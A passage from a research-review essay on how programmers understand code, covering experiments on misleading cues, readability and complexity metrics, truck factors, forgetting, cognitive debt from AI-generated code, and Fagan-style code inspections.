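The function still has two loops, a comparison and a swap, so it looks like bubble sort. But it never moves the last number in the list. It sorts `[3, 1, 2, 9]` correctly because the 9 is already in place, but it turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 3, 2]`. A reader who has replaced these lines with the label "bubble sort" will probably remember the standard version. They may even write it out correctly from memory, as Shneiderman's experts did with their own versions of the program, without noticing the error.

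In one of Wiedenbeck's studies, some programs contained a false beacon, a feature that suggested the wrong purpose, which tended to mislead readers about what the program did. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) measured how often such errors happen by asking 162 people to predict exactly what ten short Python programs would print. The participants had programmed for an average of 6.9 years, but 94 of them had used Python for a year or less.

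One program repeated two lines of code four times, roughly like this:

```python
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop and ignores blank lines, so "Done counting" appears four times. When the code had no blank lines, 15 percent of participants wrongly treated the last line as coming after the loop, compared with 59 percent when it had them. Experience made no detectable difference. Programmers commonly use blank lines to separate groups of statements, and many participants relied on them here instead of the indentation.

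Another program used functions whose names promised more than they did. It worked roughly as follows:

```python
def add_1(added):
    added = added + 1

def twice(added):
    added = added * 2

added = 4
add_1(added)
twice(added)
add_1(added)
twice(added)
print(added)
```

The program prints 4, because each function changes only its own copy of the variable and returns nothing. It would print 22 if the functions changed the variable they received. About half the participants got this wrong, and Hansen and colleagues think they expected the functions to do what their names implied. But no version used neutral function names, and some participants may not have known Python's rules. Participants with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22, which fits either explanation. The test with blank lines is stronger evidence that a cue misled readers, because only the spacing changed.

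Participants with more Python experience were more likely to make one particular error. A program made shorter versions of two lists of numbers by keeping only those within a certain range, then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. The correct last line was `[8, 9, 0]`, but 22 percent of participants wrote `[8]`, the answer for the shortened lists. One explained that comparing the shortened lists had seemed the next logical step. Hansen and colleagues call the effect of experience significant, although they print the significance level as 0.5, presumably a slip for 0.05. They suggest that experienced programmers expect each calculation to use the results of the one before.

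Even so, people with more Python experience did better overall across the ten programs. Expecting code to follow conventions usually works, because most code does. It is more dangerous in an inspection, where the reader is looking for code that departs from what people expect.

### Conventions in machine-written code

None of these experiments tested machine-written code, but they suggest how well people should read it. If the code follows conventions that an experienced programmer knows, the programmer should be able to read it about as quickly as a colleague's code. If it doesn't, as can happen with programs found by automated search, even an expert may have to read line by line and keep track of many more details. If code looks conventional but differs in one important detail, an expert may read it quickly and misunderstand it.

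Researchers could test these predictions by giving experienced programmers and beginners pairs of programs that do the same job, one written by a person and the other by a machine. The experts' lead over the beginners should be about the same on both programs if the machine's code follows useful conventions, but smaller on the machine's program if it doesn't, as it was with shuffled code. The programs in each pair would need to be similarly difficult in other respects, or the researchers might mistake the effect of a complicated method for that of an unfamiliar style.

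Reading speed alone wouldn't reveal whether experts had been misled. In the 1983 experiment, students who got the unusual averaging program wrong finished much faster than those who got it right. Researchers would have to ask about the places where a program departs from the usual pattern, such as what the altered sorting function does to `[3, 1, 2]`. A reader who answers `[1, 2, 3]` has recognised bubble sort but hasn't understood this code. Asking readers how sure they were would show whether they had noticed anything odd.

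Programmers who work with a machine's code might also learn to recognise its unusual patterns, if it uses them repeatedly. Chase and Simon attribute chess masters' skill at recognising positions to years of practice, and programmers presumably learn their patterns in a similar way. Researchers could test this by giving programmers unseen programs to read before and after several months of working with the machine's code. If they became faster without making more mistakes, and improved less on unusual code from other sources, they would probably have learned that machine's conventions.

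## Do readability scores show whether people understand code?

Experiments on readers take many people and a lot of time, so nobody could run them on every function in a large system. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that use only the code's text to estimate how hard it is to understand. A computer could apply a good formula to a million lines in minutes and list the functions most likely to confuse people. Existing formulas predict people's opinions of short pieces of code to some extent, but they are poor at predicting whether a particular person will understand one.

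### How researchers build a readability score

A readability score is a formula fitted to people's ratings. The usual example is the model Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer published in 2009. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) describes the data behind it. 121 computer science students rated 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. Each piece had 5 to 13 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, and Buse and Weimer deliberately left out complicated methods and outside context.

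They then counted features of each piece, such as its loops, operators, comments and blank lines, and measured its longest line. Finally, they fitted a model by finding the weights for these features that best reproduced the students' verdicts. To score new code, a computer takes the same measurements and applies the same weights. The length of the longest line was the most important feature, according to *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues.

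The model predicts how readable people think code is, because the students only rated it. Buse and Weimer acknowledged this, defining readability itself as a human judgement. The score is misleading when people treat it as a measure of understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines that look up a website's cookies, write them to a log and attach them to a request. The names are clear, and the readability models would rate the code as readable, but someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the lookup might fail or return nothing.

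Later readability models added features such as how regular the layout is and the proportion of names made of dictionary words. These models may not even predict people's opinions of machine-written code. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) cites a study by Sergeyuk and colleagues in which existing models' scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of AI-generated Java.

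### Two complexity metrics, worked out

Complexity metrics don't start from anyone's opinion. They count things that ought to make code harder to follow. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent routes through a function. For simple code, this is one plus the number of `if`s and loops. Cognitive complexity, a newer metric from the company behind the code-checking tool SonarQube, gives more weight to nesting. Each `if` or loop adds one point, plus another for every `if` or loop around it. The bubble sort function from the previous section scores 4 for cyclomatic complexity and 6 for cognitive complexity:

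| Part of the function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `for i in range(len(a)):` | 1 | 1 |
| `for j in range(len(a) - 1):` | 1 | 2 |
| `if a[j] > a[j + 1]:` | 1 | 3 |
| The three lines that swap two numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The date function `serial_to_date` also has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but its cognitive complexity is only 3, because its three `if`s follow one another.

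Neither metric depends on names or on whether the code is correct. Renaming the sorting function `sort_prices` doesn't change its scores, and neither does introducing the error that leaves the last number out of the sort. The Collatz function, `steps_to_one`, scores 3 on both metrics. That makes it simpler than bubble sort by either measure, although nobody has proved that it always finishes.

### Feeling and showing understanding

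In a 2019 study, Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether metrics like these predict understanding. They recruited 38 bachelor's students, 12 graduate students and 13 professional developers, 63 people in all. From ten established systems, they selected 50 Java methods (functions) that differed as much as possible on the metrics. Most had between 30 and 70 lines. Each participant received up to eight methods, which produced 444 evaluations. Participants could open the other code that a method used and search the web, as they would at work.

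After reading a method, participants clicked a button to say whether they understood it, which measured perceived understanding. If they said they did, the website hid the method and asked three questions to measure actual understanding. One was about the meaning of a name, one about what another method in the same system did, and one about why the code used an outside component. Anyone who said they couldn't understand the method scored zero.

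For their work on verifier warnings, De Silva and colleagues reused 440 of these evaluations. Their figures give this breakdown:

| Participant's response | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Said they couldn't understand the method | 136 |
| Said they understood, all three answers right | 77 |
| Said they understood, two right | 138 |
| Said they understood, one right | 72 |
| Said they understood, none right | 17 |

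Participants said they understood the code in 304 cases, but answered all three questions correctly in only a quarter of these. In 89 of the 304, they got at least two questions wrong. Some of these errors may be failures of memory, because participants could no longer see the code when they answered. Those who said they didn't understand got no questions, so the study can't show how often people understood more than they thought.

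Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five experienced programmers about four of the methods. One method, from an expense-tracking app, had misled some of the original participants. Three of the five interviewees said they understood it, but when asked to describe it precisely, one of the three realised he didn't know why it contained a loop. Another method had the worst results in the main study, and four of the five interviewees didn't understand it in the time they were willing to spend. Two people nevertheless called it understandable, including one who hadn't fully understood it himself. Studies that rely on people's own ratings, including some of AI-written code, would miss such cases.

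### Testing 121 metrics

Of the 121 metrics, 105 described the code and 11 its documentation. The other five covered the reader's experience and the popularity of the libraries used. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity and the features from Buse and Weimer's model, but not cognitive complexity. After removing metrics that largely duplicated others, Scalabrino and colleagues compared the remaining 73 with five measures, including perceived understanding, actual understanding and reading time.

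The researchers measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All the results were between −0.16 and 0.16, and 51 of the 73 metrics stayed within 0.1 of zero on every measure. Without ties, a tau of 0.16 means that two rankings agree on 58 of every 100 pairs, when chance would give 50. In one of the strongest correlations, people did slightly worse on methods whose blocks shared more vocabulary, although the researchers had expected shared vocabulary to help.

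Collecting more data weakened the results further. In an earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations, ten metrics correlated slightly with reading time, but with 444 evaluations only one did.

But this was a hard test for the metrics that describe code, because such a metric has the same value for everyone who reads a method and so can't explain why one reader succeeded and another failed. About nine people read each method, and the share of correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. A metric could therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's understanding and still give some idea of how hard a method is on average.

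### Can better methods get more out of the metrics?

Asher Trockman and colleagues responded by reanalysing the data from the earlier version and combining the metrics in a model to predict whether a reader would get at least two of the three questions right. Scalabrino and colleagues report that this model reached an AUC of 0.64, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Scalabrino and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.72 with more data and other kinds of model, but their most accurate model still misjudged a third of the evaluations. Guessing would misjudge about half, since about half the evaluations were successes.

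Even this gain is uncertain. In their study of verifier warnings, De Silva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model with a different procedure and got an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level, although most of the models still beat guessing on another measure of accuracy.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón et al., 2020) pooled data from ten studies covering 427 pieces of code. People tended to take longer over code with higher cognitive complexity and to rate it as harder, but the results for correct answers were mixed. Cognitive complexity therefore seems to reflect time and perceived difficulty better than whether people answer correctly. The studies used different tasks and participants, and did not all measure the same things.

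The time people take may be a better sign of difficulty than one might expect, at least for some tasks. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced software engineers to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. The engineers then discussed their disagreements anonymously and revised their rankings. Separately, 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers checked which of 14 common measures ranked the methods in the same order as the engineers had.

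The time students took to work out a method's output matched the engineers' ranking best, with a tau of 0.86. Their difficulty ratings matched it moderately well, with a tau of 0.64 for the task and 0.50 for the method, though with only eight methods the 0.50 wasn't statistically significant. Their accuracy on questions about the text, such as whether a variable appears in a condition, had a tau of −0.37. So some earlier experiments may have found little because they measured the wrong thing. But the engineers' ranking was itself an opinion about difficulty, though a careful one, so a method that looked simple and misled all five engineers would have been counted as easy.

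### Which of two pieces is easier?

It may be easier to compare two pieces of code than to score one. De Silva and colleagues used data from Buse and Weimer and from Scalabrino and colleagues to train models to predict which of two pieces people had found easier to understand, or whether there was no difference. When predicting the average result across readers, 96.8 percent of these models beat simple baselines such as always giving the most common answer, compared with 48 percent of the models that scored one piece at a time. The best models judged about eight or nine pairs in ten correctly. Predictions for individual readers were less reliable.

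The researchers also gave the pairs to two language models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, without training them on the data, and asked which piece was easier to understand. They compared the answers with several measures, including deceptiveness, which is how often readers claimed to understand a piece and then got a question wrong. Both models did worse than the baseline on deceptiveness. When readers had found one piece clearer but the other was less deceptive, the models chose the more deceptive piece between two thirds and three quarters of the time. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the same surface features that made people overconfident. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, and newer models may do better.

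A reliable comparison could help a programmer choose between two ways of writing the same function, and the practitioners the researchers surveyed liked this kind of use best. But the researchers didn't test the models on pairs of pieces of code that do the same job. A comparison also can't show that anyone understands either piece, since even the easier one may be too hard to understand.

The same researchers also tried adding information about what code does when it runs. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list, can't happen. If it can't find a proof, it gives a warning, even when the code is fine. Feldman and colleagues had earlier found that code with more of these false warnings was slightly harder for people to understand. The correlation was 0.23, which would explain only about 5 percent of the variation.

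De Silva and colleagues added the number of warnings as an input to six kinds of model and found that it did not significantly improve predictions of five measures of comprehensibility. At most 13 of the 30 combinations of model and measure improved, and the gains were small. The study used only the number of warnings, so the type of warning might still be informative.

### What scores for single functions leave out

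Most of these studies used short pieces of code, and some researchers deliberately removed the surrounding context. Arvan and colleagues, for example, chose methods of 18 to 22 lines that used only standard Java types, so that nobody needed to know the project they came from. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out much of what makes a system hard to understand. When De Silva and colleagues asked 38 practitioners what made existing code hard to understand, 34 chose large codebases, 24 chose poor names and 22 chose complex logic.

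The tracing example with `outer`, `middle` and `inner` shows that simple functions can be hard to follow together. None of the three contains an `if` or a loop, so each has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, the lowest possible scores. Yet the reader had to keep track of eight items at once, because the functions call one another and pass values on under different names.

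Programmers can also lower the scores by moving code around. If they move the inner loop of the sorting function into a separate function, the highest cognitive complexity falls from 6 to 3. This may help readers if the new function has a clear purpose and an accurate name, but the score falls by the same amount if the name is misleading. A machine told to keep every score low could divide up an entire system this way. At 20 lines per function, a million lines make 50,000 functions. All of them could score well without anyone knowing which ones rely on `serial_to_date` and would give wrong dates if it changed.

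Some researchers have tried to score whole systems instead. Scalabrino and colleagues describe two attempts, with opposite results. Scores on a measure by Capiluppi and colleagues, based on how files are distributed among folders, usually improved over the history of 19 open-source projects. Scores from a model by Bansiya and Davis, based on design features such as how much the parts depend on one another, got worse as two applications grew. Both results could be right, since the projects were different. But Capiluppi and colleagues didn't test their measure on people, and Bansiya and Davis compared theirs with 13 evaluators' opinions of overall quality. To find out whether either score reflects understanding, researchers would have to ask people who work on such systems to predict how a change in one part would affect the others.

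## Who understands a system too large for one person to read?

Programmers who work on large systems read only the parts that seem relevant to their task, rely on short descriptions of the rest, and ask colleagues about whatever is still unclear. A company can keep a system running for decades this way without anyone understanding all of it.

Researchers know less about how people understand large systems than about how they read a single function. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code. Most experiments have used short pieces of code, so much of the evidence about whole systems comes from records of programmers' work or from what programmers say about it.

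### Reading what the task seems to need

One experiment used a program too long to take in at once. For *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson asked twelve experienced programmers to change a 636-line text-formatting program. It filled about thirteen printed pages and had a short main program and 39 procedures and functions. Each participant had one of four tasks, such as adding bold type or centring the headers and footers. They requested one piece of code or documentation at a time, thought aloud as they worked, and took between 15 and 44 minutes.

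On average, the readers looked at a fifth of the program's procedures and less than a third of its lines. Nobody read more than about half of it, and one person read only a tenth. The readers never came across any mention of 24 percent of the procedures, so they couldn't have known these existed.

Participants decided what to read mainly by guessing from names. One who had found `putfoot`, which prints the footer, assumed there was also a `puthead`, because "you like to believe other programmers are rational". Participants traced a piece of code intensively only twice in the whole experiment. Most treated the documentation as a last resort, and one participant stopped using the descriptions after finding a misleading one.

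The participants generally did well, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson don't say how many, but they say most of these mistakes would have been obvious if participants could have run the changed program. The others are more worrying, because a programmer who doesn't know a procedure exists has no reason to test it.

The procedure may have discouraged browsing, because participants had to ask for every piece and the researchers had told them to work efficiently. All of them later said they had worked normally, though some complained about the effort of switching between pieces. In the 1987 experiment, some programmers did trace the whole program before changing it. Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference to their own program being longer, and expect thorough reading to take too much effort as programs grow. A fifth of a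 million-line system would fill 4,000 pages.

### How much time understanding takes

Programmers read selectively but still spend much of their time understanding code. The Chinese field study mentioned at the start (Xia and colleagues, 2018) put the share at about 58 percent. *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015) put it at about 70 percent. That study recorded the keystrokes, mouse movements and other actions of 18 developers working on their own projects in the Pharo programming environment, over 738 sessions and 197 hours. The developers spent 14 percent of their time arranging windows, but only 5 percent editing code and 4 percent moving around it.

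Minelli and colleagues inferred when developers were understanding a program, because no recording can show it directly. They counted any pause between one second and five minutes as understanding, and assumed the developer had left during longer ones. The counted pauses make up about 66 of the 70 percentage points attributed to understanding, but may include time a developer spent planning the next line or looking at a phone. They acknowledge this, but expect it to be offset by time spent reading documentation elsewhere, which they didn't count. Also, more than half of the sessions came from one person.

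The study gives stronger evidence that developers spend little time typing than that they spend 70 percent of their time understanding code. A tool that only did the typing would therefore save very little time. To save a lot, it would have to shorten the pauses, when developers work out what the existing code does and what to write next.

### Relying on an interface

Programmers can avoid a lot of reading if someone has divided the system well. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explained how, with the example of a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line, and prints the rotations in alphabetical order. The line "code is text" would also appear as "is text code" and "text code is", so people could look it up by any of its words.

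Parnas compared two ways of dividing this program. In the first, each module carries out one step, such as reading the text, rotating the lines or sorting them. Most programmers would probably have chosen this design. But the modules all work directly on the stored text, so anyone who writes or reads a module has to know exactly how the computer stores that text. Changing the storage format means changing every module.

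In the second design, one module stores the text, and no other module uses the storage format directly. Other modules can request, for example, the third character of the second word in line 10. An interface is the list of such requests, with a statement of what each one does. Programmers can change the storage format by changing only one module. They can also read the sorting module without knowing how the text is stored, because they only need to know what the requests return. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

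Parnas considered the first design "only comprehensible as a whole", but thought people could understand the second design one module at a time. He called this a subjective judgement and didn't test it on readers. The program was also small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, but the principle matters most in large systems. If a million-line system had a thousand modules of equal size and every interface were complete, a programmer could change one module after reading its thousand lines and a few interfaces.

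Interfaces are often incomplete, however. Suppose an online shop uses the bubble sort function from earlier, under the name `sort_prices`. Its interface says that it takes a list of prices and returns them from lowest to highest. A programmer elsewhere in the company relies on this and writes:

```python
names = ["lamp", "chair", "rug"]
prices = [40, 90, 25]
cheapest = sort_prices(prices)[0]
print(names[0], prices[0])
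```

The code prints `lamp 25`, although the lamp costs 40. `sort_prices` sorts the original list instead of a copy, so after the third line the prices no longer match the names. The value of `cheapest` is correct and `sort_prices` does what its interface specifies, so a reader could check each part this way and find nothing wrong.

Someone could cause this error without touching these four lines. If an earlier version of `sort_prices` made a copy, a programmer might remove the copying to save memory. The interface would stay the same, so by Parnas's principle nobody else should have to know.

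Interfaces also tend to leave out speed. In Parnas's second design, the interface doesn't show whether the sorting happens all at once or bit by bit as other modules request entries. Both methods give the same results, but a program that has to respond within a tenth of a second may meet that limit with only one of them.

An interface could include all such details, but other programmers would then have more to read, and the module would be harder to change. Parnas describes making this mistake when he specified the order of the rotated lines in their interface. Nobody needed that order, and it ruled out a simpler way of building the index. Programmers who write an interface therefore have to guess which details other people will rely on. Readers have to trust the guess or read the code that the interface was supposed to spare them.

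### Is a program a theory in people's heads?

Good interfaces and documentation preserve some knowledge about a system, but Peter Naur thought they would still leave out the most important part. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how the program deals with the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

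Naur's first case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group A gave B the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. A found that several of B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed these at length. B's additions would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design.

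Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

The second case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't imagine any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and guidance, but still regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

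Both cases come from Naur's own experience or from people who were involved, and neither includes measurements. The people who understood the system better had also spent much longer on it, so the cases may show only that understanding takes time. Testing this would require comparing newcomers who spend time with the documents to newcomers who spend the same amount of time with the original programmers.

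According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know three things that documentation can't fully convey: how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when new demands arise. The date function `serial_to_date` is a small test of this claim. If a comment explained that 60 stands for Excel's nonexistent day, copied from Lotus 1-2-3, a newcomer would know what the number corresponds to and why it is there, even if everyone who wrote the function had left.

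Suppose a customer wants the function to accept times of day, which Excel stores as fractions, so that 60.5 means noon on the nonexistent day. The function checks only for exactly 60, so it would return 28 February for 60.5. A programmer who thinks of 60 as a whole day will see that the check has to cover every number from 60 up to 61. The comment doesn't mention this, because its author was thinking only of whole numbers. A careful newcomer could work it out from the comment, but would first have to notice that fractions might be a problem.

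Documentation can therefore preserve facts and reasons that someone thought to write down, and a reader may be able to deduce more from them, but it can't answer every future question. In a large system, so many decisions may bear on a change that a newcomer doesn't know which pages to consult. This seems to have been group B's problem, since the relevant facts were in the documentation.

Naur goes further and calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone. If he means that newcomers won't understand the program exactly as the original programmers did, he is probably right, but this is not very important. They need to understand it well enough to change it safely, and nothing in the two cases shows that they can't. Naur accepts that a new team might develop a different theory, but warns that this would be expensive and that the theory might not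 match the code. He usually preferred to let the new team write the program again. That advice assumed that people would write the new program and learn by writing it.

Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still produces useful results. By this standard, a synthesized system whose code nobody has studied was never fully alive. The people who specified it may know what it should do in the world, but nobody has the rest of the theory.

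### How few people hold the knowledge

In 1994, someone on the Python mailing list asked what would happen if the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. The person asking had just been in a meeting where dependence on him was the main objection to using Python. Programmers later named a measure of this risk the truck factor, which is the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project was in serious trouble.

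Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used the history of changes to work out who could maintain each file, giving every developer a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × (1 if they created the file, otherwise 0) + 0.164 × (their changes) − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

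Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben then changes it 20 times. Ana scores about 4.2 and Ben 6.0. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score. Ana's score is only 71 percent of Ben's, so the method now treats Ben as the file's only author.

To find a project's truck factor, Avelino and colleagues removed the developer who had authored the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files had an author left. In 65 percent of the projects, they had to remove only one or two people.

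A truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had thousands of short installation recipes from many contributors. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes included and 2 without them. Avelino and colleagues left them out because the program itself doesn't depend on them.

Developers from 67 of the projects also answered a survey. In 84 percent of the valid answers, they agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself. So the method seems better at finding the people who know most than at predicting what would happen without them.

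The score counts only changes, so it would be the same whether Ben had understood all 20 of his changes or had accepted them from an AI without reading them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code distorts estimates of expertise. If developers approve machine-written changes under their own names, a project could appear to have several experts on a file that nobody has studied.

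Developers often leave projects. *Myth* (2024) describes a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and 45 percent stopped contributing for a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning. But *Myth* disputes the belief that losing core developers is critical for such projects. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that when a project loses all the developers in its truck factor, newcomers sometimes take over, mainly because they need the software themselves. This is evidence against a strong reading of Naur, although the newcomers may still be able to ask earlier developers for help.

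### How programmers forget their own code

People lose knowledge of a system even if they stay. *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed developers from ten GitHub projects. Each named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated from 1 to 9 how well they knew its contents. The study compared 60 of these ratings with the record of changes.

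Researchers have asked whether familiarity with code fades along the curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed for memory in general. The curve is R = e^(−t/s), where R is the share of the material a person still remembers t days after studying it, and s is the strength of the memory. With a strength of 1, a person remembers 37 percent after one day and 14 percent after two. With a strength of 3, it takes three days to fall to 37 percent.

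The curve fitted the ratings well only after Krüger and colleagues allowed for other influences. How well developers knew a file correlated moderately to strongly with how often they had changed it and how much of its current code they had written. To the researchers' surprise, developers who said they kept track of other people's changes to their files did not know the files any better. If this holds more widely, people who mainly follow an AI's changes to their code may not understand it well. But the survey didn't test that, and "keeping track" could mean anything from careful reading to glancing at a list.

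The ratings are self-reported, and people often overestimate how well they understand code. Krüger and colleagues checked the answers by asking how long the file was and when the person had last changed it. They excluded developers whose answers were far off, in case they had the wrong file in mind or weren't taking the survey seriously. But some of those developers may have forgotten the most, so the results could understate forgetting.

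Truck factor estimates would be less reassuring if they accounted for forgetting. If nobody else changes the file, Ben's score for his 20 changes is the same five years later as it is the next day.

### Cognitive debt

These problems are older than AI coding tools, but the tools may make them worse by adding code faster than people can learn it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later, cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding, and intent debt is the absence of written goals and reasons. A team could reduce its technical debt by using AI to tidy its code while its members understood less and less of the system.

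Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. The students built a software product quickly, but after seven or eight weeks they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

The story fits Naur's theory, which Storey cites, but it is one teacher's account of one team. Storey says the code may also have been messy, and nobody tested whether cleaning it up would have solved the problem. Student teams had similar trouble long before they had AI.

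Storey doesn't expect anyone to understand a whole system, and cites older case studies in which no developer did. A team's members need to understand enough between them to change the system safely. In a February 2026 blog post, Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-made change before release.

Requiring one person to fully understand each change would prevent the worst case, in which nobody has looked at a change. It wouldn't guarantee that anyone understands how the changes work together. In the shop example, one person could fully understand `sort_prices` and another the code that prints the lamp's price, and neither would see the error unless they knew what the other knew. The rule also creates a truck factor of one for every change, and that one person will start to forget it. Nobody has said how to check that a person "fully" understands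 something, beyond asking them.

"Cognitive debt" has more than one meaning. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, some researchers use it for a decline in an individual's thinking and skills, and the term first appeared in a study of 54 people writing essays. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, use the working definition given earlier, a gap between what people understand and what their work requires. They apply it to individuals and teams, and to current and future work.

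This definition usefully allows a team to have gaps in its knowledge without being in debt. Nobody has to understand a prototype that the team will throw away next week. But the definition makes the debt hard to measure, because nobody knows what future work will require. A team that doesn't know why `serial_to_date` checks for 60 may never need to find out, or may need to as soon as a customer asks for times of day.

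Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from 2025 and 2026, mostly articles by practitioners. The sources describe developers who can't explain code they have approved, who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and who spend four hours on a repair that would have taken ten minutes "when someone understood the system". Several writers say this loss of understanding builds up unnoticed because the code works and the tests pass.

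The researchers deliberately don't count how many sources report each problem, since people who write about cognitive debt aren't typical of programmers in general. They also searched for phrases such as "lack of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams that had no trouble. The accounts aren't fully independent either. The largest number appeared in March 2026, the month after Storey's blog post, and many respond to it. The review shows what practitioners worry about and gives plausible reasons, but it can't show how common the problem is.

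### Can a team measure what it understands?

The evidence for cognitive debt in working teams is mostly testimony, as it was for Naur's theory in 1985. Researchers have measured which code people open, how long they pause and who changes which file, but these don't measure how well a team understands its system. Controlled experiments have compared what individuals understand with and without AI, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that few studies have examined gaps in people's understanding of actual software.

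Some of the practitioners in the review propose indirect measures, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure and what share of its changes cause one. Both numbers should get worse if people stop understanding the system, but they also get worse for other reasons, including a harder product or less testing. Another proposal is that each quarter a team would list the files that change most often, pick out those that an AI helped write, and check whether two engineers can explain each one. This tests people directly and doesn't leave the knowledge with a single person, but an engineer who can explain a file may not know what depends on it.

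Storey mentions a sign that comes closer to this, which is that someone makes a change and gets a result they didn't expect. A team could record such surprises by having developers write down what they expect a change to affect before they run it. The record would cover only the parts of the system that people change, and would miss any effect that nobody notices.

Teams that measure understanding also have little evidence about what to do with the results. Practitioners recommend smaller changes, written reasons for decisions, working in pairs and having colleagues explain code to one another, but according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies that measure understanding to score whole teams and never use the scores to judge individuals, because developers who fear a bad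 score may hide what they don't know.

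## How fast can people check code, and how much do they miss?

Since the 1970s, engineers have kept records of code inspections, in which people read code to look for mistakes. Careful readers get through one or two hundred lines an hour, and even under good conditions they miss about a fifth to a half of the known defects.

### Fagan's inspections

In a code inspection, people read code systematically to find defects. Programmers were already checking one another's work in informal meetings of varying thoroughness when *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a stricter procedure used at IBM. The usual team has four members: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the inspection.

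Each member first studies the code alone, mainly to understand it. The team then meets, and one member explains the code in their own words, covering every branch at least once. The others look for errors as they listen. They don't discuss solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one aim at a time. Afterwards the programmer corrects the errors and the moderator checks the corrections. If the corrections change more than 5 percent of the code, the team inspects all of the code again.

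Fagan found that people have to learn how to look for errors, so inspectors use checklists of questions such as whether a test uses the right variable. One error in a sample report is that the program runs a check on names one time too few, like the altered bubble sort that stops before the last number. Explaining a loop aloud may help people find errors like these, since the speaker has to say where the loop ends and can't just call it "bubble sort".

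For systems programming, which includes operating systems, Fagan suggests planning for 125 lines an hour when people prepare alone and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. Most teams find fewer errors after two hours in a meeting, so each meeting should last no longer than that, but a team can hold two a day.

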